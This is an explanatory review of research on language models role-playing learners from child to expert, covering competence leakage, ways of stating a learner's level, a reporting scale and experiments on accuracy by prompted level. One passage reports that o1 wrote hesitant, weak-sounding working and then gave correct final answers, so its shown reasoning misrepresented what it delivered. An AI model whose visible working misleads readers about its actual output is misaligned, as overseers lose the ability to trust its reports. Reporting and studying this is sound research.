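# How consistently language models role-play learners, from child to expert

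## What a simulated learner is and how its level is described

A simulated learner is a language model made to answer and talk like a learner at a stated level, such as a seven-year-old, a Grade 3 pupil, a chemistry undergraduate or an expert. Teachers practise their questioning on simulated learners, developers test tutoring software with them, and examiners use them to estimate how hard a question is before any pupil sees it. All of these uses depend on the model staying at the stated level. A teacher learns little from a simulated pupil who is meant to struggle but solves everything, and a class of such pupils would make every exam question look easy.

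### Language models in a role

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to answer correctly, follow instructions and be helpful. The text it receives is called the prompt. The system prompt is a standing part of this text that sets the task before a conversation begins. The simplest way to produce a simulated learner is a persona prompt, which only describes the role the model should play, such as "you are a 5th-grade student". This instruction doesn't change the model itself, which keeps whatever ability it had to solve the problem. Some developers add a knowledge profile, an explicit list of what the simulated learner knows, does not know and wrongly believes.

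Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate working before it replies, and some let the developer choose how much. In a role-play, this working could help the model check its reply against the learner's profile, but it could also lead the model to solve a problem that the learner would get wrong. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) compares GPT-5.5 with reasoning set to "none" and to "high" to isolate the effect of reasoning on simulated pupils.

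The same study used four LLM judges, which are language models that grade another model's output against a written standard. Each judge received the pupil's profile, the conversation so far and a codebook defining the ways a reply can break the profile. Where at least three judges agreed, the researchers kept the majority label, and they settled the remaining cases by hand. LLM judges make it practical to check thousands of replies, but because they are language models too, their verdicts need checking against people's.

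Simulated learners predate language models. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) traces them back to rule-based tutoring systems of the 1980s and 1990s, whose programmers wrote out the steps of an ideal solution and the faulty steps a pupil might take instead. Statistical models followed, including Bayesian knowledge tracing (1994), which estimates whether a pupil has mastered a skill from four probabilities: that the pupil knows the skill at the start, learns it along the way, guesses correctly without knowing it, and makes a mistake despite knowing it.

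Older rule-based simulated pupils that were given only a faulty subtraction rule had no correct one to fall back on, but somebody had to foresee every error and write it down. Language models can converse about anything with very little preparation, but they have also learned the correct procedure. Early experiments did show that assigning a role can change a model's behaviour. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023) reported that models playing people of different ages in a simple gambling game reproduced human-like developmental stages in how much they explored, and that models playing experts in a field outperformed models playing non-experts. Simulating a particular child's arithmetic, however, requires much more than a shift in the right direction.

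### What the simulations are for

What a simulated learner needs to do depends on its use. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, sorted 73 papers by main aim: 23 were about generating data, 19 about social learning (a human student teaches or works beside a simulated one), 17 about training teachers and 14 about evaluating content such as exam questions.

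Teacher practice requires a pupil whose difficulty is known in advance and does not change. Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) point out in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* that a trainee in a real classroom may meet a particular confusion about fractions once and never again in comparable form. A simulator can supply it on demand. But if the simulated pupil masters a hard idea after one small hint, the trainee wrongly learns that small hints are enough. Yuan and colleagues call such a simulator a "pedagogical placebo".

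When a simulated learner is used to test a tutor, how it responds to teaching matters most. *KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI assistants with simulated novice, intermediate and advanced users to see whether an explanation that suits one overwhelms another. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated chess student as the source of reward when training a tutor, so errors in the simulator cause errors in what the tutor learns. For example, a simulated student that improves whatever the tutor does would reward bad teaching as much as good.

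When simulated learners are used to try out exam questions, nobody needs to read a conversation. Pilot studies with real pupils can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, so *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model to play a whole classroom, counts the share of simulated pupils who get each question right, and compares it with the share of real pupils who do. For this purpose, an individual simulated pupil can be quite implausible as long as the pattern of right and wrong answers across the class matches that of real pupils.

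### The competence paradox

All these uses share a difficulty. Developers train models to be correct and helpful, but a model playing a learner must fail to give some right answers that it could otherwise produce. Yuan and colleagues call this the competence paradox. According to them, it arises because a model cannot "unknow" a solution method it learned in training, so expert knowledge still shapes the output even when the prompt describes a novice. The usual failure is competence leakage, in which the simulated learner shows knowledge, reasoning or self-awareness that its profile rules out.

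Evidence from outside education suggests that ignorance is hard to simulate. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families play survey respondents with little knowledge of a field. They paired obscure real items with similar invented ones, such as psyllium husk with "Psyllyer humb", and stated in the prompt that the respondent had never heard of the item. When asked directly, none of the simulated respondents claimed to recognise a real item, across 96 questions at each of two models. But where the documented facts about a real item were favourable, respondents rated it on average 0.32 points higher than its invented counterpart on a seven-point scale, and the gap was positive for all five models tested. The effect is modest, and it depends on the invented names being fair stand-ins for the real ones, which the researchers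 could match only imperfectly. It is still a good reason not to take a simulated learner's "I don't know that" as proof that the knowledge has not affected its answers.

Skills are harder for a model to withhold than facts. A fact such as the capital of France is a single statement that the model either gives or withholds. Apartsin and colleagues argue that a skill applies across whole families of problems and is linked to related skills, so suppressing it has to work on every problem that requires it without impairing other skills. They also distinguish performing well from performing as specified, and a high score on ordinary benchmarks doesn't guarantee the second.

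A model can often carry out the learner's faulty method, since a wrong rule for subtraction is no harder to apply than the right one. But it has to use the wrong rule every time, even though the right one is always available. The paradox therefore doesn't establish whether stronger models do this better or worse than weaker ones, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Raphael

Raphael is a simulated Grade 3 pupil from a system on which teachers practise drawing out a child's thinking, and his profile appears in Xu and colleagues' study of leakage in such conversations. He has just worked out 325 − 74 and got 351. The correct answer is 251. Raphael goes column by column and always takes the smaller digit from the larger, no matter which number is on top: 5 − 4 = 1 in the ones, 7 − 2 = 5 in the tens, and 3 comes down in the hundreds. For any problem abc − def, with letters standing for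 digits, he writes

|a − d|, |b − e|, |c − f|

where the bars mean the size of the difference regardless of sign. This is a misconception in the strict sense, a stable wrong rule that produces the same kind of error on every problem where it applies.

The profile also grants him a good deal. He has memorised subtraction facts within 20, knows the names of the ones, tens and hundreds places, and can explain carrying in addition. He does not know regrouping (borrowing a ten from the next column) or how to check a subtraction by adding. If a teacher walks him through borrowing he follows along for the moment, then goes back to his own way on the next problem. His rule and the profile together settle what he should answer:

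| Problem | Raphael should answer | Correct answer | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 325 − 74 | 351 | 251 | The tens column needs borrowing |
| 325 − 30 | 315 | 295 | The tens column needs borrowing |
| 120 − 70 | 150 | 50 | The tens column needs borrowing |
| 386 − 142 | 244 | 244 | No column needs borrowing, so his rule works |
| 18 − 9 | 9 | 9 | He knows it by heart |

The second row is the most revealing. In one conversation, a teacher asked how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325, and the simulated Raphael replied 295, which is correct but out of character for the learner being simulated.

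Yuan and colleagues set three requirements for a simulated student, and Raphael's case shows why one is not enough. The first, which they call fidelity of error, requires the learner to apply its misconception consistently wherever the misconception is relevant. Raphael should therefore answer 351, 315 and 150 whether the questions use plain numbers or are word problems about apples.

Their second requirement, epistemic consistency, is that mistakes and explanations must be traceable to the stated limits and stay stable over equivalent problems and over a conversation. Suppose Raphael answered 305 to 325 − 30. A weak pupil should get this wrong, but nothing in his profile produces 305, so a teacher could not work out his method from that answer. Raphael would also fail the requirement if he wrote 315 and then explained that he ought to have borrowed.

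The third requirement, the boundary of competence, is that the learner must perform at its normal ability outside the stated limits. Raphael has to get 386 − 142 and 18 − 9 right. Without this requirement, a developer could satisfy the first one simply by making the pupil fail at everything. The requirement also explains why "I don't know" is a bad answer to 120 − 70, because Raphael's profile gives him a method that he should use to reach 150.

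An overall score shows none of this. A simulated pupil who got half of all subtractions wrong at random might get the same test mark as Raphael but would be useless to the teacher.

### Eight ways to state a level

Most simulations start from something much thinner than Raphael's profile. The table puts him into each of the common forms of description.

| Form of description | Raphael in that form | What it fixes | What the model has to guess |
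|---|---|---|---|
| Age or school grade | An eight-year-old; a Grade 3 pupil | Voice, and roughly which topics have come up | Which of those topics he has mastered |
| Ladder from child or beginner to expert | The bottom rung | Order, and depth of talk | Nearly everything within a rung |
| Relative label | A "below average" pupil | Direction from the norm | How far below, at what, and among whom |
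| Official achievement level | "Basic" in mathematics | A published account of what such pupils can do | Which problems this pupil misses |
| Language-proficiency scale | No useful entry | Range of grammar and vocabulary | All subject knowledge |
| Numeric ability value | One unit below a question's difficulty | Expected rate of success | What the wrong answers are |
| List of skills | Place value yes, regrouping no | Where he fails | What he writes when he fails |
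| Named misconception | Takes the smaller digit from the larger | The wrong answer itself | His voice, and all else he knows |

Prompts that specify a learner's age tend to describe how the learner talks. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a test of how safely AI assistants treat children, has a model play a child aged 7 to 11. The model is told to use simple language, write messages of one to three sentences, and sound curious, worried or embarrassed as the scene requires. These instructions suit a safety test, but they would not produce Raphael, because the age range includes both children who may never have met three-digit subtraction and children who finished learning it long ago. A school grade covers a narrower range and is tied to a curriculum. *The Imperfect Learner* (2025) bases its simulated pupils on what schools expect in grades 1 to 5, and their mastery scores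 start at around 7 out of 10 on Grade 1 questions and fall on questions from higher grades. But a curriculum describes what a pupil should have learned, so it doesn't identify the gaps in Raphael's knowledge that interest a teacher.

A scale of named levels covers the widest range of ability in the fewest words. *S³-Bench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who talk with voice assistants. Each user is a beginner, undergraduate, graduate or expert, and also has a character trait such as patience or overconfidence. Higher levels call for more technical depth and more detail about methods. The benchmark can leave a beginner's false beliefs unspecified because its users mostly ask questions, but those beliefs must be specified for a simulated learner who has to answer questions.

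Relative labels leave the model to decide what a student at each level is like. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*. They prompted models to act as low-, average- or high-proficiency students but said little about what such students are like, because they were partly studying the model's own idea of them. Anyone who uses such a label for a practical purpose relies on that idea without having studied it.

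Official achievement levels have the advantage of being based on a real test. Acquaye and colleagues use the levels from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US national survey of school attainment. Their simulated classroom is 25% Below Basic, 35% Basic, 25% Proficient and 15% Advanced, which is close to the usual national pattern, and the simulation can be compared with published results for each question. However, the levels describe groups, and two Basic pupils may fail on quite different problems.

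Language scales measure proficiency in a language rather than knowledge of other subjects. The Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR) runs from A1 for beginners to C2, and the Japanese-Language Proficiency Test (JLPT) from N5 up to N1. According to the CEFR descriptors reprinted in *Grammar Control in Dialogue Response Generation for Language Learning Chatbots* (2025), an A1 speaker can ask and answer simple questions on very familiar topics and depends on repetition and rephrasing. A professor of physics may be at A1 in Spanish, so a language level can define how a simulated learner sounds without defining what the learner understands.

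Researchers often apply these scales to the tutor. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) instructs the tutor to keep to A1 grammar and vocabulary when talking with a simulated student. Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, do the same for Japanese and show how differently a prompt can describe the same level. Their short prompt describes N5 as "absolute beginner", while their long one adds a precise description, a sample dialogue and 100 expressions that the student knows.

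A numeric value looks like the most exact description of all. It comes from item response theory, a statistical model that places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. In the simplest version, the one that Acquaye and colleagues fit to their simulated classrooms, the chance that student n answers question i correctly is

P = exp(β − δ) / (1 + exp(β − δ))

where β is the student's ability and δ the question's difficulty. When the two are equal the chance is one half; when ability is one unit lower it is about 27%. Raphael does not behave like this. On written problems that need borrowing his chance is zero however easy they are, and on the others he is close to certain. The formula describes populations well and is silent on why any one pupil errs. There is a practical obstacle too: a model has to turn the number into behaviour, and *PS²* (2026) describes the control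 that hand-written proficiency prompts give as limited and sometimes inconsistent.

A list of skills describes what the learner knows rather than how much. Apartsin and colleagues represent a simulated student as a row of ones and zeros, one per skill, where 1 means retained and 0 means forgotten. KnowSim, a system by Lee and colleagues, is more detailed. It breaks a topic into concepts, records which concepts depend on which, and marks each as unaware, struggling, partial or well known. Either scheme would record that Raphael lacks the skill of regrouping, but not that he answers 315.

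Only a named misconception does that. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) argues that a useful simulator has to capture the misconception behind a student's answers, and it distinguishes behaving like a student from merely sounding like one. But somebody has to know the misconception and state it precisely, and a rule about subtraction doesn't help when the teacher turns to fractions. Raphael's profile works as well as it does because it combines a misconception with a grade, a list of skills and some set phrases.

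However the learner's level is described, the model still determines the answer in plain prompting. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) identifies this as the weak point of common methods, because a model told to play a student of low mastery tends to perform at its own level. A better description leaves less to guess but does not force the model to answer at the level described.

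### A scale for reporting: E0 to E4

"A weak student" may mean entirely different things in two papers on simulated learners. Yuan and colleagues therefore ask every developer to state what the learner can draw on at a given moment, where its errors come from, and whether and how its state changes. They condense the answers into a five-step scale, E0 to E4. The systems listed below at E1 to E3 are their examples; those at E0 and E4 are the closest fits from other work.

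- E0, unspecified. Nothing defines the learner's knowledge, errors or development. The bare "low-proficiency student" of Li and colleagues belongs here.
- E1, static bounded. The learner has a fixed set of knowledge or errors that does not change during the interaction. GPTeach, in which new teaching assistants rehearse office hours in computer science, gives each simulated student a background, a mood and a set difficulty such as confusion over variable scope.
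- E2, curriculum-indexed. An outside signal of progress updates what the learner can do. Agent4Edu, which generates answer records for adaptive tests, tracks proficiency as a variable and lets remembered concepts fade along a forgetting curve.
- E3, misconception-structured. An explicit and stable model of wrong beliefs or partial procedures causes the errors. In MATHVC, a virtual mathematics classroom, each simulated classmate works from a deliberately damaged copy of the problem, and a controller filters out or regenerates any reply that mentions a quantity missing from that copy.
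- E4, calibrated or learned. Data from real learners determine both the learner's state and how it changes. StudentSim trains a model on the pooled records of many students and then specialises a copy on the records of each one.

StudentSim only partly meets the last definition. Its records of what students did on their own are real in all three of its subjects: chess, English writing and mathematics. In chess and mathematics, though, a language model worded the tutor's guidance, and a chess engine or an answer key, not a real student, determined the response to it.

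Raphael's case shows a flaw in the scale. By its definitions he is at E3, because an explicit wrong rule causes his errors. But under the scale's reporting card, a system may claim a step only if it also meets the criteria for every step below it. E2 requires a rule for updating the learner's state, and Raphael is designed not to change when taught. Read strictly, the criteria place him at E1. Generative Students, a system that gives each simulated test-taker a list of mastered, unknown and confused concepts, has the same problem, although Yuan and colleagues present it as a clear example of E3. The scale combines two separate questions, how exactly the errors are specified and whether the learner develops, and the second hardly matters for a pupil meant to stay the same.

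A high step also doesn't show that the model follows its specification. The step records what a developer has specified, so a model playing Raphael at a declared E3 still breaks the role if it answers 295. Yuan and colleagues offer the scale as theory and have not tested it on working systems. The scale is useful because it replaces a vague claim with one that can be tested. Almost any answer to 325 − 30 is compatible with "plays a weak pupil", but Raphael's profile allows exactly one.

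### Four senses of consistency

"Consistent" has several meanings in this field, and a simulated learner can be consistent in one sense but not in another. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025), which studies personas in general, measures consistency both within one persona and between different personas, across tasks from surveys to conversations. Simulated learners require finer distinctions than these two.

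The usual test of consistency between levels is level ordering, which means that answers become more accurate as the prompted level rises. A simulated Grade 3 pupil should score below an undergraduate, and the undergraduate below an expert. This condition is necessary but rather weak, because scores of 95%, 97% and 99% would satisfy it even on a university exam, where a real class of eight-year-olds would score far below 95%.

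The same learner should fail for the same reason across questions. Raphael's wrong answers of 351, 315 and 150 share one explanation, and his correct answer of 244 is consistent with it. A simulator can order levels perfectly and still lack this consistency if its weaker pupils make more errors but make them at random.

Consistency across turns is consistency within a single conversation. Raphael may answer 315 when the question opens the conversation and 295 after ten minutes of a teacher's hints. Persona drift is the weakening of an assigned role over a conversation, often towards the model's behaviour with no role. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures this drift in settings that include teaching. Asking the simulated person about itself may not reveal the drift. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) reports that models playing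 students with ADHD kept describing their assigned traits when asked, even as those traits faded from their unscripted conversation. The paper also notes that the conversation may have offered fewer occasions to show the traits. This third sense of consistency is the hardest to define for a learner who is supposed to learn, because some change is correct and the test has to separate learning from drift.

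The last kind of consistency is between knowledge and wording. A model can say that you have to borrow from the hundreds in a child's short, halting sentences, or give Raphael's answer of 315 in textbook prose. A learner's wording is easier to produce than a learner's knowledge, and listeners notice it first, so they may miss that a model that sounds convincingly like an eight-year-old is doing arithmetic at an adult's level.

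## Whether answers improve as the prompted level rises

Level ordering is the easiest kind of consistency to test because it needs only questions with known answers. A researcher asks one model the same questions at each level, changing only the level in the prompt, and counts the right answers. Accuracy should rise from the lowest level to the highest. Without real pupils for comparison, though, the test can't establish whether a simulated eight-year-old scores like a real one.

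### A score for the order

Benedetto and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Simulate Students' Responses to Exam Questions*, gave GPT-3.5 a skill level from 1 to 5 and asked for the answer that a student at that level would pick. They also devised a monotonicity score, which condenses a model's accuracy at every level into one number. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* applies the score to SAT questions and writes it as a difference:

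M = ρ − P

Here ρ is the correlation between the accuracies and an ideal line that rises in equal steps from 0 at the lowest level to 1 at the highest. ρ equals 1 when the accuracies lie on any straight rising line. P is a penalty for drops in accuracy from one level to the next. Each drop adds its square root to the penalty, so a drop of 0.04 (four percentage points) adds 0.2.

The table applies the formula to four invented simulators:

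| Invented simulator | Grade 3 pupil | Undergraduate | Expert | ρ | P | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 60% | 90% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 97% | 98% | 99% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | 30% | 94% | 90% | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| D | 98% | 98% | 98% | none | 0 | 0 |

Correlation depends on the direction of a change, not its size, so A and B both get full marks even though B's Grade 3 pupil is almost as accurate as its expert. C loses more than a third of the marks because its expert is slightly less accurate than its undergraduate, although C's pupil is far more believable than B's. D's accuracy never changes, so its correlation is undefined and by convention counts as 0.

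*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work that scored how well models' accuracy rose with the prompted level. On school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), GPT-3.5 scored 0.86 and the stronger GPT-4 only 0.74. Benedetto and colleagues called this a "curse of hyperaccuracy". Newer models have replaced both, so the result is mainly of historical interest, and it supports less than the phrase suggests. With five levels, accuracies that rise at least once and never fall score at least 0.71, even if four of the levels tie. A score of 0.74 could therefore come from accuracies that barely rise but never fall, or from accuracies that rise more steeply but drop at some level.

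Benedetto and colleagues also found that trivial rewording of the prompt changed the results. At the highest prompted level, GPT-3.5 answered 90% of questions correctly, compared with 92% when given no role. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* cites this as a sign that prompting pushes scores at every level towards the ceiling. But the best simulated student should perform about as well as the model does without a role, so only the scores at lower levels could confirm this.

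### Simulated children from the age of one

The most detailed early experiment on age, *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024), reached a more hopeful conclusion. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 1,296 children aged one to six and gave them false-belief tasks, which test whether a child understands that another person can believe something untrue.

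In one task, a parent acts out a story with puppets. Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard, and while he is at the playground, his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent then asks where Maxi will look for it. The correct answer is the cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know his mother moved the chocolate. In the other task, the child sees a candy box, learns that it holds pencils, and has to say what a twin sister will think is inside. Real three-year-olds often fail such tasks, but most children pass them by about four and a half.

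The researchers wrote the parent's lines in advance and had the model write all the child's replies. They set the child's age in three ways. A plain prompt introduced a transcript of a conversation between, say, a three-year-old and her mother. In a longer prompt, they cast the model as an expert in child development and had it explain how understanding of other minds changes with age before continuing the transcript. The third kind of prompt didn't mention an age but opened with about 100 turns of real conversation with a child of the intended age, taken from CHILDES, an archive of recorded child speech.

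Overall, older simulated children gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5 followed this pattern with the plain prompt and the real transcripts, but not when it had to explain the theory first. GPT-4 did best when it explained the theory first. In the chocolate task, however, GPT-4 was mostly right even when simulating a one-year-old, the same failure Benedetto and colleagues described.

The language changed with age too. The researchers measured the length of the child's replies and their size after compression, which is smaller for repetitive text. Both measures rose clearly between ages one and two, then levelled off. Real children's language keeps developing well past two, from two-word phrases at that age to complex sentences at four and short stories after five.

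Some replies imitated a young child's speech but still gave the correct answer. One simulated one-year-old replied "Cup-cup! Choco!", correctly naming the cupboard. A simulated two-year-old said "Cupboard!", and the model added a note explaining that a child of this age doesn't yet grasp that Maxi has a false belief and would therefore name the cupboard. A child who failed the task would have named the drawer, so the model described the theory correctly but gave a passing answer as an example of failure.

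The accuracy figures for the youngest simulated children are hard to interpret. Milička and colleagues excluded replies that did not address the question, which GPT-4 rarely gave except at age one. A real one-year-old couldn't follow the script, so there is no human score for comparison. The tasks are also well known, and the researchers think it plausible that the models' training data included them, perhaps along with the ages at which children pass.

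*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* covered a wider span of ages in its gambling game, using GPT-3.5 and a small open model called Vicuna-13B. The simulated players, aged 2, 4, 7, 13, 20 and older, chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Their winnings rose with age up to 20 and then levelled off. In a separate test on academic multiple-choice questions, models playing experts in the relevant subject scored higher than those playing experts in other subjects. But *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) points out that the experiment didn't test the models without a role. The gap could mean that the right expertise helped or that the wrong expertise did harm.

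### School and student levels in newer models

On ordinary school and exam questions, a short description of the student now changes a model's accuracy very little. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* reports a test in which models answered 379 SAT algebra questions as five kinds of student. Gemini 3.1 Flash-lite answered 96.8% correctly as a "struggling student who has low mastery of most algebra concepts" and at least 99.7% in every other role. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini scored between 99.2% and 99.7% in all five roles.

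The researchers tried several other prompts on Gemini, including the one from Benedetto and colleagues. They also built a control without role-play, which assigned a set number of errors for each level to random questions.

| Method | Near-expert | Average | Struggling | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the student | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 0.90 |
| Description, with step-by-step reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
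| Skill level from 1 to 5 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 89.7% | 0.88 |
| A teacher predicts the student's answer from a skill list | 100% | 89.4% | 86.5% | 0.95 |
| Random errors at set rates | 85.9% | 57.8% | 44.6% | 0.98 |

The plain description has a higher monotonicity score than the 1-to-5 prompt, even though its levels are only a third as far apart. With three levels, any correctly ordered set scores at least 0.87, so 0.90 is close to the minimum for a correct order. The random errors, which have no common cause, score better than any of the prompts.

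Asking the model to reason step by step removed the small difference the description had made. Asking it to predict a student's answers instead of playing the student made more difference than any other prompt, but the struggling student still got 86.5% of the questions right.

Relative labels such as "weak" and "strong" do no better. Li and colleagues had six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, play weak, medium and strong students on four exams: the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English exam, and the two parts of the SAT. Accuracy rose from weak to medium to strong in only four of the 24 combinations of model and exam, about as many as chance would produce, since three levels can fall into six orders. The strong student outscored the weak one in 16 combinations, which may reflect a faint tendency in the right direction, but never by more than 2.8 percentage points.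 On the medical exam, o4-mini scored 79.9% as a weak student and 77.2% as a strong one.

A much more explicit prompt can lower some models' performance. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) first tried a single sentence saying that the student was above or below average in mathematics, and saw no difference in the output. They then wrote a detailed description of a low-performing middle-school pupil who miscalculates, second-guesses, counts on fingers and gets frustrated. The prompt told the model to make realistic mistakes and to label each one. In their example of the intended behaviour, a pupil asked for the age of a father five times as old as his nine-year-old daughter adds up nines and gets 44 instead of 45.

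The researchers ran each model three times on 100 grade-school word problems. They also tried a second step in which the model checked its reply against the stated level and revised it.

| Model | No role | Low performer | Low performer, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
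| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

According to the paper's introduction, most models lose less than 5%, but in these results four of the seven lose 12 points or more. The losses vary widely, and neither size nor general strength predicts which models' scores fall. OpenAI's o1, the only one of the seven built to reason at length before answering, lost no points. It made the mistakes it was prompted to make, then corrected them before giving its final answer. Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that this self-correction comes from training models to check their own work.

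When o1 played the low performer, it nevertheless sounded weak. An LLM judge rated the contrast between each model's low and high performer from 1 (none) to 3 (strong), and gave o1 2.7, the same as Llama 3.1 70B. Someone who read only o1's hesitant working, and not its final answer, would have thought it was staying in role.

Extra details in the persona also weakened the effect of the prompted level. When the prompt also gave the pupil a racial background, Claude's score as a low performer rose from 74.0% to between 88.0% and 89.7%, depending on the group. A worked example of a poor answer raised the score to 93.3%. Developers often add a biography or an example to make a simulated pupil more lifelike, and on this evidence either can make the pupil better at mathematics.

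A prompt can lower a model's accuracy a long way, in Claude's case to 27.0%. It's unclear whether that is the right accuracy for the pupil, because the prompt never stated how many problems the pupil should miss, and the researchers say they weren't trying to match real students.

### Six levels of education

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested the most education levels, giving nine open models the roles of an uneducated person and of people with primary, middle-school, high-school, college and graduate education. In each role, each model answered 21,575 questions from 27 tasks, which ranged from law and history to algebra and logic puzzles.

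The researchers measured order with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of levels. Tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six levels make 15 pairs, so 12 right and 3 wrong would give (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. The researchers counted a result only if it held up when they resampled the answers 10,000 times.

The largest Llama and Gemma models showed a significant, correct ordering of the levels on 51% to 88% of the tasks. The smaller versions, and all three sizes of Qwen, mostly showed no significant order. On average, each step up in education added 0.7 percentage points, but the graduate role did not follow this pattern.

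The size of this effect agrees quite well with the flat SAT results, despite the apparent contradiction. Five steps of 0.7 points add up to 3.5 points between no education and a graduate degree, and Gemini's near-expert and struggling algebra students were 3.2 points apart. A difference this small becomes statistically reliable with thousands of questions, but it is still far too small for a teacher or an examiner to use.

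The effect of the prompted level is also small compared with the effects of details that should not matter. In the same experiment, giving the models a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst cases. A researcher who compares one "primary school" prompt with one "college" prompt may therefore be measuring the effect of incidental wording rather than level. Varying the irrelevant details as well as the level would help separate the two effects.

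Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to strengthen the roles in two ways: telling the model that its knowledge should match the stated level, and having it answer without a role and then revise in the role. Neither consistently improved the ordering of answers by level, and revision often made it worse, probably because the model stayed close to the good answer it had already written. Revision had the opposite effect for Claude in the word-problem test, where the first draft was already in the role, so the effect seems to depend on whether the role is given before the first draft.

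Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak effect of short prompts partly to vague relative labels. Numeric ability values fail because the model never learned to interpret the scale. In one earlier experiment they cite, a measure of agreement with the requested ability reached only 0.02 to 0.04 before further training. *PS²* reports that finer steps also cause problems, with prompts starting to reverse the order at five to seven levels.

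### Why the two ends of the scale behave differently

The high-performing pupils in the word-problem test scored within 5.6 points of the model with no role. The competence paradox hardly affects them, because the model has to withhold knowledge only when it plays a low-level role. But an expert role can't add knowledge, and may at best get the model to use what it would otherwise have left unused.

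A model that answers 99% of questions correctly without a role can gain at most one percentage point when playing an expert. When playing a small child, it can lose up to 99 points, or about 74 if the questions have four options and the child guesses. Nearly all of the difference between the child and expert scores therefore has to come from the model suppressing what it knows.

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested expert and low-knowledge roles on the same questions: 198 PhD-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. Six models from OpenAI and Google answered every question 25 times in each role. The prompts described the expert as "world-class", the layperson as having no special training, the young child as someone who "sometimes mixes things up", and the toddler as a four-year-old who thinks the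 moon is made of cheese.

On the PhD-level questions, no expert role improved any model. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models did not improve significantly in any expert role. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did modestly better in all five, gaining 8.9 points as an engineer. This gain is compatible with the asymmetry, because a model that scores well below full marks may have unused knowledge that a role can draw out. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that people expected a lot from personas when language models first appeared, "but it matters less today".

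The low roles had more effect, but not consistently. On the PhD-level questions, o4-mini did significantly worse as a layperson, a child and a toddler, and GPT-4o did worse as a toddler. But Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8 points as a young child, which the researchers attributed to a quirk of that model. They were testing whether roles improve answers, so their prompts only assigned a role and didn't ask for the mistakes a toddler would make. A prompt that demanded errors might have a larger effect.

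Very specific expert roles can still improve accuracy a little. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had a model write a new expert role for each question, such as a specialist in Minoan civilisation for a question on ancient history. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points with each step from a broad expert to a niche one. These roles also name the question's topic, so part of the gain may come from that hint.

People with PhDs in the relevant field get about 65% on GPQA Diamond, so a model that scores higher with no role would have to miss some questions to play such an expert accurately, and many more outside the expert's own field. When Basil and colleagues cast Gemini 2.5 Flash as an expert in an unrelated subject, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 attempts, typically on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. They list this as a failure, which it is for someone who wants correct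 answers, but declining is a more faithful portrayal of an economist facing a question on quantum physics than a correct solution would be.

### Questions that are too easy or too hard

A flat result doesn't always mean that a role has failed, because an undergraduate and an expert should both get nearly everything right on an easy test. The item response formula calculates the chance of success from the gap between ability and difficulty. Suppose a child has an ability of −3, an undergraduate 1 and an expert 3. On a question of difficulty −3, they succeed 50%, 98.2% and 99.8% of the time. The child scores much lower than the others, but the undergraduate and the expert are less than two points apart, a difference that chance can easily hide on a test of 100 such questions. On a question of difficulty 2, they succeed 0.7%, 27% and 73% of the time, which puts the undergraduate and the expert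 46 points apart.

The grade-school word problems can therefore show whether a simulated weak pupil performs like one, but not whether a simulated expert knows more than a simulated undergraduate. The SAT algebra questions can't distinguish those two either. But that doesn't explain the simulated struggling student's score of 96.8%, since a student who has mastered little algebra should miss many of these questions.

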